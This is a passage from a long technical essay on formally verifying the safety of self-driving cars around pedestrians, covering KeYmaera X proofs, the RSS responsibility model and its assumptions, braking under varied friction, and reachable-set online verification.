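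KeYmaera X follows the same plan in much smaller steps. One of its rules replaces [α ∪ β]*φ* with two separate tasks, [α]*φ* and [β]*φ*, so that each of the car's options can be handled separately. Other rules remove the loop and the motion until only statements about real numbers are left, which a known procedure can settle. For passive safety, Mitsch and colleagues wrote a 12-line script, which KeYmaera X expanded into 51,956 proof steps and ran in 268 seconds, most of them spent on arithmetic. Mitsch and colleagues had to supply the invariants, which they call the most important insight in all of their proofs. Fulton and Platzer explain in *Safe AI for CPS* that such proofs need human help because the general problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can settle every statement of this kind on its own.

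### Errors in position, speed and braking

The basic model assumes that the car measures its own position and speed exactly and that its brakes always deliver *b*. Mitsch and colleagues relax these assumptions one at a time. In each case, the resulting error may take any value within a fixed bound, and the car has to allow for the worst one.

An error of up to Δ*p* in the car's measured position adds Δ*p* to the margin. With half a metre of error, the 14.9 m margin for the slower pedestrian becomes 15.4 m. To allow for error in the measured speed, the car uses the highest speed consistent with the measurement. If the true speed may be 0.5 m/s above a reading of 10 m/s, the margin is 16.1 m. Weak brakes have a larger effect. The worst case is a car that accelerates fully on a good surface and then has to brake on a poor one, so the formula keeps *A* and reduces *b*. If the brakes may deliver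 only 80% of what the car commands, the margin grows to 18.0 m.

Mitsch and colleagues prove a separate theorem for each kind of error, but none covers all three together. Making all three changes to the formula at once gives about 20 m for the slower pedestrian, which is plausible but would need its own proof. An error in the pedestrian's position requires no new theorem, because the car can treat her as a larger object, leaving an extra metre of distance if perception may misplace her by a metre.

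None of these bounds involves probability. Fulton and Platzer argue that a safety analysis cannot ignore a disturbance just because its chance of occurring is 5%, since it may still occur at some point on a long drive. This holds for a worst-case guarantee, but many real sensors have no firm worst-case error. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also allow a bound that holds only with some probability, such as the range that contains most measurements. The safety guarantee then also holds only with some probability.

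### Proving that the car can still make progress

The basic controller is safe but crude. It can only accelerate fully or brake fully, so it would brake hard as soon as the gap fell below 14.9 m. In a refined version, the car may choose any acceleration in between and checks whether that choice is safe. Holding 10 m/s then requires a gap of 14.1 m, and braking gently at 2 m/s² requires 13.2 m. The refined version needs a second formula for a car that would stop before the cycle ends, because the first formula would treat the car as rolling backwards after stopping and could miss a collision that had already happened.

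Mitsch and colleagues proved separately that the robot can reach a destination. Their first result is that, on an empty straight lane, the robot can reach a target zone and will never overshoot it, provided the zone is long enough for its approach speed. With the example's brakes and delay, a robot approaching at 2 m/s needs a zone longer than 0.73 m.

The second result concerns a junction where an obstacle crosses the robot's path. The proof assumes that the obstacle keeps to a minimum speed, so after enough cycles it must be past the crossing point. The robot then accelerates for one cycle and, even if it gains no further speed, reaches the other side within a calculable number of cycles. This theorem uses ⟨ ⟩, so it shows that the robot can cross if it makes the right choices. A stricter version uses [ ] to show that a robot whose controller accelerates as soon as the way is clear always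 crosses before a deadline.

These results are less informative about pedestrians than the safety theorem is. One covers an empty lane and the other a junction with a single obstacle, so a steady stream of people on a zebra crossing could keep the car waiting indefinitely without contradicting either theorem.

### People whom the theorem leaves out

The model does not cover a person who moves faster than *V*. If *V* is set to 2 m/s and somebody runs at the car at 5 m/s from 15 m away, the car accelerates for one cycle, brakes as hard as it can, and hits the runner at 4.7 m/s. The developer can raise *V* to 5 m/s, but the car must then leave 5.8 m more room around every pedestrian. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version in which the car tracks any number of obstacles and assumes a different top speed for each. A car could use it to leave more room for a child than for a man with a walking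 frame, but only if its perception system can distinguish them.

The theorem also does not cover anyone the perception system misses, because a missed detection is not a bounded error. If someone first becomes visible 5 m ahead, the invariant fails at that moment, and from then on the proof guarantees nothing about that person.

Passive safety also permits the contact in the worked example, where the car stopped 8 cm from a person who then walked into it. This is reasonable if the car has stopped in its lane, but less so if it has stopped on a pedestrian crossing.

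Some gaps come from mistakes in the model. A test ?*F* discards every run in which *F* is false, so it can easily discard too much. For example, an engineer might want to assume that nobody steps out within the car's braking distance, and might put that test after the line in which the car chooses its acceleration. The test then discards every run in which the car speeds up towards a nearby person, and KeYmaera X will accept a proof that a car with no brakes is safe. Selvaraj describes this kind of error, in which the model's assumptions about the surroundings prevent collisions even though the controller never brakes. A second kind arises when the assumptions are so strict that the controller never has to do anything. In the extreme case no runs are left, and every safety statement about the model is trivially true. Selvaraj and three co-authors proved that certain conditions rule out both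 errors. The same safeguard is worth requiring of any proof in a safety argument, because the prover's approval does not show whether the model is sound.

### How far proofs have reached into industrial software

Selvaraj tried this on a real product, studying the part of Zenseact's software that manages an automated lane change. The study checked one requirement, that the car must always move to the side it is indicating. Selvaraj translated the existing code by hand into two kinds of state model, and a program searched each model for a violation. Both searches found one, and reviews and simulation then confirmed a bug in the code.

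Proving the code itself went less well. Selvaraj rewrote the component in SPARK, a programming language with built-in proof tools, and described in detail what each part should do. The tools could not prove that the code met some of these descriptions, and gave little indication of whether the code or the description was wrong. Translating code by hand also does not scale to large programs, so Selvaraj and colleagues tried two algorithms that learn a model by running the code. One failed, and the other produced a model that nobody verified.

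In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) used KeYmaera X at the design stage to verify several designs for a car that keeps to its lane. A safety controller keeps the car from exceeding a given speed at or beyond a given point, for example by making it stop before it reaches a person. In the model, the ordinary planner may request any acceleration within its limits, so the proof would still hold if that planner were a neural network. Through the proof attempts, they also found which assumptions the design depended on, and they used these to sharpen the requirements and define the operational design domain. They did not prove that meeting the speed condition prevents a collision, or that the code matches the design.

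*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proves safety for the part of the RSS rules that governs distances ahead and behind. It extends the result to Python programs by proving that each program does only what the verified model allows. It leaves the safety of sideways movement as an open problem, because a car can change its sideways direction without stopping first. This gap is serious for pedestrians, who mostly enter the car's path from the side.

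None of these projects verified the complete decision software of a car in service. Today, engineers can more realistically verify a small safety controller that can override a large unverified planner, or use the proof to derive a check that runs while the car drives.

### Proofs written with AI

Much of the effort in these proofs has been expert work, and the amount needed is falling quickly. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to KeYmaera X. The language model proposes a proof script and KeYmaera X runs it. If the script fails, the model summarises what went wrong and tries again. The researchers chose five problems that KeYmaera X's own automation could not solve, including a train with air brakes and the cooling system of a nuclear plant. GPT-5 proved all five, within a limit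 of $24 each. A human expert had needed three days for the cooling system, while the first successful batch of runs took 47 minutes. When the researchers replaced the summaries with a full list of past attempts, only two of the five proofs succeeded.

None of the five problems involves a road vehicle, although the train's braking problem is close to a car's. Nobody has to trust the language model, because KeYmaera X checks each step and rejects faulty proofs. Kabra and colleagues also had GPT-5 design controllers by working out when each action is safe, and it succeeded on four of the five. For a car, this would mean finding a formula such as *safe* automatically.

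When proofs take little effort, writing the model is the harder part, and a theorem prover offers much less protection against mistakes there. In *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2025) gave language models 20 university-level problems about motion, in plain English, and asked for formal models in a logic closely related to the one used here. o3, OpenAI's best reasoning system at the time, succeeded on 14 of them when given five attempts at each. For the other six, it produced formal models that may have been right but were too complicated for the automatic check. GPT-4o, an older system, succeeded on four, so current systems can probably do better than the 2025 figures suggest.

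The worked example in the same paper shows how small a modelling error can be. The task is to find the average speed of an object that travels at three speeds in turn. A first version of the model allowed each stage to last zero seconds, so the object never moved and every answer counted as correct. Changing one assignment into a test fixed the error. Kabra and colleagues could detect it automatically because the textbook supplied the right answer. Engineers modelling a car on a street have no such answer, so they would have to compare the model's predictions with measurements from test drives.

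## Using a rule of responsibility: the RSS model

Passive safety protects anyone who moves no faster than *V*, but a car that obeys it has to drive very slowly past every person standing near the kerb. RSS lets the car drive faster by assuming that other road users behave reasonably. Its guarantee is weaker, because it rules out only collisions that the car causes, while passive safety rules out any collision while the car is moving.

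Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based RSS on the duty of care in tort law, the branch of law on compensation for harm. The duty requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could injure others, and courts decide what was reasonable after an accident. RSS defines "reasonable" with formulas, so that a car can check its driving in advance. The formulas are meant to match what people regard as careful driving and to keep the car from holding up traffic. They also have to be simple enough for a developer to prove that the car obeys them.

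The formulas make five informal rules exact:

1. Do not hit anyone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

Under the right-of-way rule, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction. The avoidable-accident rule applies once somebody else has behaved improperly. The car then assumes that this person will carry on as before, and it must brake or steer out of the way if it can do so without endangering a third party.

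### The distance to the car in front

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. The rear car travels at speed *v* and the front car at speed *u*. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at its strongest rate *B*. The rear car accelerates at *a* throughout its response time *ρ*, and then brakes at its weakest permitted rate *b*. To stay clear, it needs a gap of

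*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*),

or no gap at all if this comes out negative. The first three terms are the room that a car needs to stop for a stationary obstacle, as in the earlier sections. The last term is the distance that the front car covers while it brakes, which the rear car may subtract.

For two cars travelling at 15 m/s, one behind the other, the worst case in this example is that the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5 s response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 7.75 m during its response and reaches 16 m/s. It needs another 32 m to stop, while the front car stops in 14.06 m. The required gap is therefore 7.75 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 m.

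If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, it would need a gap of 39.75 m. Assuming that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s² reduces the gap to 25.7 m, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², a rear car that left 25.7 m can hit it at 4.7 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that regulators should fix such values, because they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

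When the gap falls below *d*, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car must make a "proper response". It may do anything within its acceleration limit for the time *ρ*, then it must brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close in both directions, and the direction that became unsafe last determines the response. Cars side by side on a motorway are always too close lengthwise, so if one drifts towards the other, it must stop drifting rather than brake.

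Under these definitions, a road user who collides without having made the proper response is to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everyone always responds properly, a result they call "utopia". Their proof considers two road users at a time. A car works out its proper response to each of the others separately and then obeys the strictest limit, so it never has to analyse all of them together.

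### What RSS assumes about pedestrians

The paper devotes about a page to pedestrians. It keeps the same definitions but changes the numbers, and it also requires the car to determine where each pedestrian might go and whether she or the car has priority.

A pedestrian's route is clear on a zebra crossing or the pavement of a fast road, but not on a residential street. For residential streets, RSS therefore assumes that she can change direction only so quickly and that in an emergency, after her response time, she continues in a straight line. If she is standing still, that line may go in any direction. Pedestrians have priority on a residential street, while at a crossing with lights priority follows the signal. On a fast road cars have priority, and they need not allow for someone on the pavement suddenly running out. If a pedestrian without priority steps out while the car still has room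 to stop, the car must let her cross.

For a person standing on a residential road, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of 0.5 s and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s². In that time she moves 25 cm and reaches 1 m/s, and she then takes another 25 cm to stop. A car must therefore be able to accelerate for its own response time, then brake, and still stay more than 50 cm from where she was standing.

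This calculation assumes that she stops. The ball contains the places she could reach if she noticed the danger and responded properly, not everywhere she could be by the time the car has stopped. Somebody who starts walking at the same rate and keeps going at 1.4 m/s leaves the ball after about 0.7 seconds.

The difference is large in practice. The car that travels at 11 m/s, and may accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second before braking at 5 m/s², needs 20.15 m to stop. Under RSS it must therefore start braking about 20.7 m from a person standing in its lane, whereas passive safety with a running speed of 3 m/s required 29 m. The two rules differ even more for somebody beside the lane. Read literally, the 50 cm condition allows the car to keep going at 11 m/s when a woman stands 15 m ahead and one metre to the side of its path, because her ball doesn't reach the path. If she then walks into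 the road without looking, and the car brakes half a second later, it hits her at 5.1 m/s, 1.7 seconds after she starts walking, when she is nearly a metre inside its path. The car must swerve if it can do so safely, but a narrow street may not leave enough room.

The woman in this example has priority, but the blame appears to fall on her because she did not stop within half a metre. The paper's example of a runner on a residential road supports this reading. The runner moves at 10 km/h, and her possible paths form a triangle in front of her, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give as roughly 15 m long. Cars should not enter her route within that distance. If a car enters it further away and she runs into the car because she didn't stop, she is responsible. The 15 m figure is doubtful. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that they used the same parameters as for the standing person, but those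 give a stopping distance of only about 5 m at this speed.

RSS also requires a car to allow for someone in every hidden place, moving at any speed, except in situations that it defines as unreasonable. A child running out from behind a parked car is one of these exceptions, so the car may assume that it will not happen. The rule about limited visibility therefore gives less protection than its wording suggests in the case most people would think of first. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend such exceptions by pointing out that a driver who assumed the worst behind every obstruction could never join a main road. This argument is good for hidden cars at junctions but weaker for children on a residential street, where the car could drive at 20 km/h.

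### Which assumptions are reasonable

RSS does not set values for its parameters, and other safety models need the same kind of values. The engineering standard IEEE 2846 lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer has to consider. An overview of the standard (IEEE, 2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The standard describes common traffic situations and lists the quantities that need a limit in each. For a person crossing the road, these include her speed, how fast she can change direction and her response time.

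The standard is stricter than RSS in one useful respect. Its crossing scenario explicitly includes pedestrians who cross against the signal, so a developer cannot dismiss them as unreasonable. Another scenario covers road users, including pedestrians, hidden at a junction. But the standard only lists the quantities and does not set their values. When IEEE prepared its overview, the only such values it could find in regulations were for cars. Germany, for instance, allowed developers to assume that a vehicle in front brakes at no more than 10 m/s².

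Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) tried to supply the missing numbers for pedestrians in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, using almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen. They found 1,464 cases of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car away from marked crossings, and took the highest value of each quantity as its limit. The highest speed was 8.24 m/s and the highest acceleration was 6.45 m/s². With that acceleration, and braking still at 2 m/s², the ball around a standing person would have a radius of 3.4 m rather than 50 cm.

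Adopting these maxima unchanged would be a mistake, because a single tracking error in the video can set the limit for all pedestrians. The highest value, 6.45 m/s², is more than twice the acceleration that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues quote for the sprinter Usain Bolt. A campus at midday also has few small children. Even so, given these figures, 2 m/s² is not an obvious upper limit.

The measurements from other studies listed in IEEE's overview vary just as much. The next table applies the passive-safety formula to some of the speeds, for the car travelling at 11 m/s that needs 20.15 m to stop.

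| Measured speed | Room needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s, average at a crossing without signals | 24.5 m |
| 4.0 m/s, fastest jogger in a laboratory | 31.8 m |
| 4.6 m/s, fastest jaywalker in one study | 33.5 m |
| 8.24 m/s, fastest person crossing in Aachen | 44.0 m |
| 12.4 m/s, fastest running jaywalker | 56.1 m |

The definition of "reasonably foreseeable" does not determine which speed in this table a developer may use as the maximum. A speed of 12.4 m/s is technically possible, since somebody did run that fast, about as fast as the best sprinters in the world. Deciding whether it happens often enough to be "credible" requires a judgement about acceptable risk. A developer who chooses 4.6 m/s should report how many pedestrians exceed it in the places where the car will drive, and regulators should ask for that figure.

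IEEE has since published a separate guide to choosing and checking such values. IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026) also announces an amendment to the standard that covers more scenarios and types of road user. The eight companies with votes in the working group include Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators attend only occasionally, as observers. Developers of self-driving cars therefore have a large say in what counts as reasonable behaviour by other road users. According to the scope statement on IEEE's *WG* page, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

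### What the formal proofs cover

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved their results on paper. Other researchers have since examined the logic and checked parts of it by computer.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes an RSS rule as a condition paired with a proper response. The condition may refer only to present quantities, such as current positions and speeds. The rule is sound if the car avoids a collision whenever it starts the response while the condition holds. With a sound rule, the car can therefore check the condition to confirm immediately that it has a safe response.

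Hasuo's proof for one car following another compares their speeds over time. Since the front car brakes harder, once it is slower than the rear car it stays slower until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops. The formula for *d* ensures that the gap is positive at both moments, so it is positive throughout. Hasuo stresses that the argument holds only if *b* is smaller than *B*.

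The five rules of RSS are informal, so the claim that a car following the formulas also behaves responsibly is, in Hasuo's words, not a theorem "in a rigorous sense". He offers an informal argument for it instead. The lack of a proof matters because the claim has commercial value. Hasuo notes that manufacturers face a vague and possibly very large liability for accidents, and that RSS would give them a clear boundary.

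The KeYmaera X proof in *Slow Down, Move Over* covers the same following situation with a loop invariant like the one for passive safety. If *x* and *y* are the positions of the rear and front cars, the main part of the invariant is

*x* + *v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *y* + *u*²/(2*B*).

If the rear car brakes at its weakest and the front car at its strongest, the rear car never stops beyond the point where the front car stops. Every permitted action keeps this true. The paper also proves the rule for two cars approaching each other in one lane. Both cars have to brake, so the safe distance is the sum of the distances they need. This proof, like the one for following, assumes that *b* is smaller than *B*.

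Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff, in *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, used the proof checker Isabelle to show that cars in a lane never collide if they all follow RSS. They report that they had to correct the original paper proof, and they found variants with shorter safe distances. They state that the proof assumes every car knows exactly where all the others are and how they are moving, no car mistakes a pedestrian for another car, all road users follow the same strategy, and all of them stay in their lanes. A child who chases a ball into the road violates the last two assumptions.

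Rizaldi and Immler (2020) also used Isabelle in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, for the narrower task of verifying programs that decide whether a car is keeping a safe distance. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the RSS approach from single lanes to junctions, and reports that a condition found this way was safe in experiments without being overly cautious.

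These proofs give good grounds for trusting the RSS formulas when vehicles meet other vehicles under the stated assumptions. They do not cover the 50 cm ball used for pedestrians. A prover could easily verify that part too, but the theorem would still assume that the pedestrian stops.

### A crash that the formula misses

A developer can accidentally violate the condition that the rear car has the weaker brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast found this problem while examining RSS for Intel, and they report it in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). Intel, Mobileye's owner, funded the work and employed Weast.

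The formula compares only the places where the two cars come to rest, so it can miss a collision that happens while they are still braking. Suppose the rear car travels at 25 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car travels at 15 m/s and brakes at 3 m/s², with no delay. The rear car stops in 39.1 m and the front car in 37.5 m, so the formula gives a safe gap of 1.6 m. But the rear car starts out 10 m/s faster, and its harder braking reduces the difference by only 5 m/s every second, so it would gain 10 m on the front car over two seconds. With a gap of 1.6 m, it hits the front car after less than a fifth of a second.

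Koopman and colleagues add a missing check for cases where the rear car is faster at the end of its response time and has the better brakes. The developer must also calculate how much the gap shrinks before the speeds become equal, and the car then keeps the larger of the two distances.

The RSS theorem assumes *b* < *B*, so this is not an error in the theorem, but people may choose values that break the assumption. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher *b* for self-driving cars because they can brake better than a typical human driver, and a developer might pair this with a realistic *B* for a heavy lorry. Pedestrians raise the same problem on a smaller scale, because RSS assumes that they brake at 2 m/s², more weakly than almost any car. If a car at 5 m/s follows a jogger at 3 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of 25 cm with no response delay, but the car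 needs 67 cm.

### Ice, hills and bends

Even the corrected formula depends on how hard the car can brake, and *b* is not a fixed property of the car. Koopman and colleagues trace it back to basic mechanics. The road can push back on the tyres with at most *μ* times the force that presses the car onto the road, where *μ* is the coefficient of friction. On level ground this limits braking to *μg*, with *g* = 9.8 m/s². On a downhill slope at angle *θ*, the car presses less firmly on the road and gravity pulls it forwards, which leaves

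*b* = *g*(*μ* cos *θ* − sin *θ*).

With *μ* = 0.7, a typical value for a good surface, the car can brake at 6.9 m/s² on the flat and 5.9 m/s² on a hill that drops one metre in ten. On the same hill covered in ice, with *μ* = 0.1, the car slides down at constant speed with its brakes fully on, so no following distance is long enough.

Cars also can't brake as hard in bends, because the tyres use part of their grip to turn. On the surface with *μ* = 0.7, a car that takes a bend of 25 m radius at 11 m/s can brake at only about 4.9 m/s². Cars turn like this at junctions, where many people cross.

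With brakes that delivered 6 m/s², the car in the earlier passive-safety example needed a gap of 14.9 m to a pedestrian who could move at 2 m/s. At 3 m/s², it needs about 27.4 m. If its software still uses 14.9 m, the car can be travelling at 6.9 m/s when it hits a person walking towards it, even though the proof is correct for brakes that deliver 6 m/s².

Koopman and colleagues list many other reasons why braking can differ from its assumed value, including worn tyres, overheated brakes, a patch of ice under only one of the two cars, and a lorry's cargo of slime eels spilled across the road. They reject assuming the worst everywhere, because it would require gaps that people would not accept on a dry summer day. In one of their calculations for cars at 25 m/s, a car on ice behind a car on a good surface needs a gap of more than half a kilometre.

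One proposal is to divide the operational design domain into many small parts, called micro-ODDs. One might cover dry, level roads and another icy hills. Each has firm limits on friction, slope and braking, so a developer can prove the car safe within it and test the worst case on a track. While driving, the car estimates which micro-ODD it is in and applies the safe distances for it. If none fits the conditions, the car switches to a defensive mode, such as stopping.

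The choice between micro-ODDs depends on probability, and Koopman and colleagues apply the same idea to pedestrians. Traffic would come to a standstill if cars assumed that every parked vehicle hid a child, but a car that ignored the possibility would eventually kill one. They suggest that the car estimate the risk from context. The risk would be low in the middle of the night, higher when children are nearby, and very high when a ball rolls into the street, at which point the car should slow to a crawl. This is much closer to what careful drivers do than RSS's assumption that hidden pedestrians stay put.

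Koopman and colleagues admit that uncertainty remains, but the proposal confines it to whether the car has recognised its surroundings correctly. This helps because engineers can measure how often the car gets this wrong. However, the resulting guarantee is still probabilistic ("at most once in ..."), and the mathematical framework for switching between micro-ODDs was still future work in 2019.

### Causing an accident and having one

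In 2024, people argued online about how much RSS proves. David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, offered it as an example of how formal proof could be useful in the physical world. He imagined a layered system in which engineers would verify the car's basic software and estimate how often its sensors fail. A neural network could drive, as long as a simpler, verified program blocked any action that broke the RSS rules. Manheim wrote that if everyone followed the rules, such cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong.

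Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, objected that RSS does not prove this. A road may be more slippery than the car estimates, or the software may misread the layout of the street even though every sensor works. His main complaint was that RSS in effect assumes that pedestrians follow RSS too, and real pedestrians do not. He added that a car could satisfy the model and still drive recklessly among pedestrians if the model's assumptions about them were wrong.

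Manheim conceded that he should have said the cars would only *cause* accidents when their sensors were wrong, not that they would only *have* them, and he changed the text. He also added the assumption that nobody jumps out in front of the car. But he stood by his main argument that safety in traffic has to mean each participant behaves responsibly, because no driver can avoid hitting someone who leaps from behind an obstacle at the last moment. He pointed to the priority of pedestrians on residential streets and to the 50 cm ball as evidence that RSS does require care around them. At the suggestion of the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, he relabelled his claim as provable safety "modulo assumptions", meaning safety that holds if the assumptions do.

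Manheim is right that a guarantee against all collisions is impossible, and his corrected claim is easier to defend than the original. But part of it is true by definition, because RSS counts a car as the cause of an accident only if the car broke an RSS rule. The claim's value therefore depends on whether the rules describe responsible driving. They come close when one car is following another, since other drivers have brakes, a licence and a strong interest in not crashing.

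Habryka's argument is stronger for pedestrians. The 50 cm ball that Manheim cites protects a person who notices the car and stops within a second. The woman who walked into the road without looking was visible the whole time, and the car had 15 m to slow down. Most people would expect a careful driver to slow down when somebody is standing at the edge of a residential street, but the 50 cm condition does not require this. A driver who did so would probably have avoided her.

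A developer can repair much of this without giving up RSS. The parameters in the formulas can be changed, so the car could use RSS for vehicles and assume that pedestrians may keep walking, or start running, until it has stopped. It would then drive more slowly near people, and the developer could calculate and justify the reduction in speed. The safety argument should also count every collision with a pedestrian, regardless of who is responsible under RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters. That makes particular sense for pedestrians, because a company that picks its own limit on how they move is also deciding which of the people its cars hit were to blame.

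## Computing where pedestrians could go, including those out of sight

A car has to work out where pedestrians could be by the time it stops, because they may keep walking or start running until then. The passive-safety formula gives a crude answer because it treats everyone as running straight at the car at top speed. A car on the road has better information because it has measured each person's position and motion. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich uses those measurements to check every new plan, several times a second, before the car drives it. The group calls this online verification.

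### The reachable set of one pedestrian

A pedestrian's reachable set contains every position she could occupy at a given time if her motion stays within stated limits. *Set-Based Prediction of Pedestrians in Urban Environments Considering Formalized Traffic Rules* (Koschi, Pek and colleagues) limits her speed to 2 m/s, roughly where walking turns into running, and her acceleration to 0.6 m/s² in any direction.

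The woman in the first example is walking towards the road at 1.4 m/s. If she keeps the same speed and direction, she will be 2.8 m further on after two seconds. An acceleration of 0.6 m/s² can shift her by at most 0.6 × 2²/2 = 1.2 m in that time, so her possible positions form a disc of radius 1.2 m around that point. The 2 m/s limit on her speed cuts off the front of the disc. She needs at least one second to reach that speed, covering 1.7 m, and can cover only 2 m in the next second. She will therefore be between 1.6 m and 3.7 m further on. If the sensors may be wrong by 0.2 m about her position and 0.2 m/s about her speed, the range widens to between 1.0 m and 4.1 m. The car also adds a circle of radius 0.35 m for her body.

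Koschi and colleagues tested these sets on recordings of 11 pedestrians made from a moving car, and of 389 pedestrians on a street in Zurich. Every recorded position lay inside the predicted set. However, the first test covered only people who were walking. For some of them, the allowance for error in speed was as high as 1.5 m/s, which alone adds 3 m to the set over two seconds.

The acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s² is low for a pedestrian who starts from rest. One who accelerates at 2 m/s², the value in the RSS example, moves 1 m in the first second, while the set of positions computed for her extends only 0.3 m. The method raises its limits when it measures a higher speed or acceleration, but by then a child who sprints from a standstill has left the set.

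### One cycle, step by step

Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, put a safety module between the car's planner and its controls. In each cycle the module does four things:

1. It computes the reachable set of every detected road user, in short slices of time so that no moment falls between two checks.
2. It takes the first part of the planner's trajectory and attaches a fail-safe trajectory, which brings the car to a safe state by braking or swerving.
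3. It computes the space that the car itself could occupy along this combined path, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect control, and looks for any overlap with the other sets in the same slice of time.
4. If there is no overlap, the car starts on the new path and stores its fail-safe part. If the module finds no plan without an overlap, the car carries out the fail-safe trajectory from the previous cycle.

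Suppose the car is travelling at 11 m/s, 24.2 m from the line the woman is walking along. With the same brakes and delay as in the first example, it needs 17.6 m to stop. The planner proposes holding the car's speed for one more cycle of 0.2 seconds. If the car then brakes, it stops after 19.8 m and 2.9 seconds. In that time the woman could veer up to 2.5 m towards the car, which leaves 21.3 m of road that she cannot reach. The module approves the plan and stores the braking manoeuvre.

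One cycle later she has walked on as expected, and the line is 22 m away. The planner again proposes holding the car's speed, which would again mean stopping after 19.8 m, but now she could reach any point beyond 19.1 m. The module rejects the plan, and the car carries out the stored manoeuvre, which stops it after 17.6 m. The car doesn't have to search for an escape at the last moment, because the module has already checked this manoeuvre against everything she might do within the limits. The stored manoeuvre has the same role as the loop invariant in the proof of passive safety.

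Pek and colleagues point out that this arrangement lets engineers change the planner, or use machine learning in it, without certifying it again. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the planner's decisions, which are checked using reachable sets and fail-safe plans. The checking module needs only a few thousand lines of code, so proving it correct is realistic. Rizaldi used Isabelle to prove that the part that predicts other vehicles' positions is correct. The proof accounts for rounding errors in computer arithmetic and assumes that sensor errors stay within their bounds.

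The fail-safe manoeuvre should not be too gentle. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses braking at 4 m/s² because a comfortable stop takes longer, and the areas that other road users could reach grow in the meantime. A car travelling at 11 m/s takes 2.75 seconds to stop when braking at 4 m/s² and 1.8 seconds at 6 m/s². With the limits above, a person standing by the road could move 2.3 m during the gentler stop and 1 m during the harder one.

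Computing time limits how many people the car can handle. Koschi and colleagues needed 23 ms per pedestrian to predict two seconds ahead in slices of 0.1 seconds. Twenty pedestrians in sequence would take almost half a second, too slow for a 0.2-second cycle. Slices of 0.5 seconds cut the time to 5 ms per pedestrian, but each slice must then cover everywhere a person could be during that half second, so the car becomes more cautious. Their code ran in MATLAB on an ordinary computer, and a version written for speed should be much faster.

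The group has tried the method on real roads and in simulation. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes test drives of an early version at Carnegie Mellon University. Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff published a fuller version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020. The group's university, TUM (2020), reports that in simulations of everyday traffic, the module prevented accidents and brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies without making it drive any worse. These are the developers' own results, and they support the claim that a car can be cautious and still drive well, but they don't measure how often real pedestrians exceed the assumed limits.

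### Assuming that people obey traffic rules

If a man is walking beside the road, a metre from the kerb, his reachable set under physical limits alone extends 1.7 m into the road after three seconds. Koschi and colleagues shrink the set by keeping only the positions that the traffic rules in the Vienna Convention allow. Pedestrians may be on the pavement, or on a crossing where they have priority. The man's set then ends at the kerb, so the car can pass him at normal speed.

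People break these rules, so the method drops them in stages, separately for each person. If a pedestrian is approaching the kerb too fast to stop there, the method predicts that she will step into the road but stop as soon as she can. At 1.4 m/s, with an assumed deceleration of 0.6 m/s², stopping takes her 1.6 m. If she goes too far into the road for that prediction to hold, the method predicts that she will cross by the shortest route, within a corridor 2 m wide. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the group's prediction software, works in the same way for other road users. According to its documentation, dropping an assumption leaves the car less room to drive in.

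In one example from Koschi and colleagues, a pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb at 1.4 m/s, and the computed set of places she could go covers only part of the street. Half a second later she has taken another step, and the set extends across the whole street. A car at 13.8 m/s travels 6.9 m in that half second.

This weakens the guarantee when a pedestrian breaks a rule. The module checked the stored fail-safe manoeuvre against the smaller area she could lawfully reach, so the manoeuvre may lead into the area she could now reach. The risk is greatest with a person standing at the kerb, since nothing in her motion shows that she is about to step out. The guarantee is therefore closer to that of RSS than to passive safety, although the car reacts to a violation without waiting to see whether the pedestrian will correct it.

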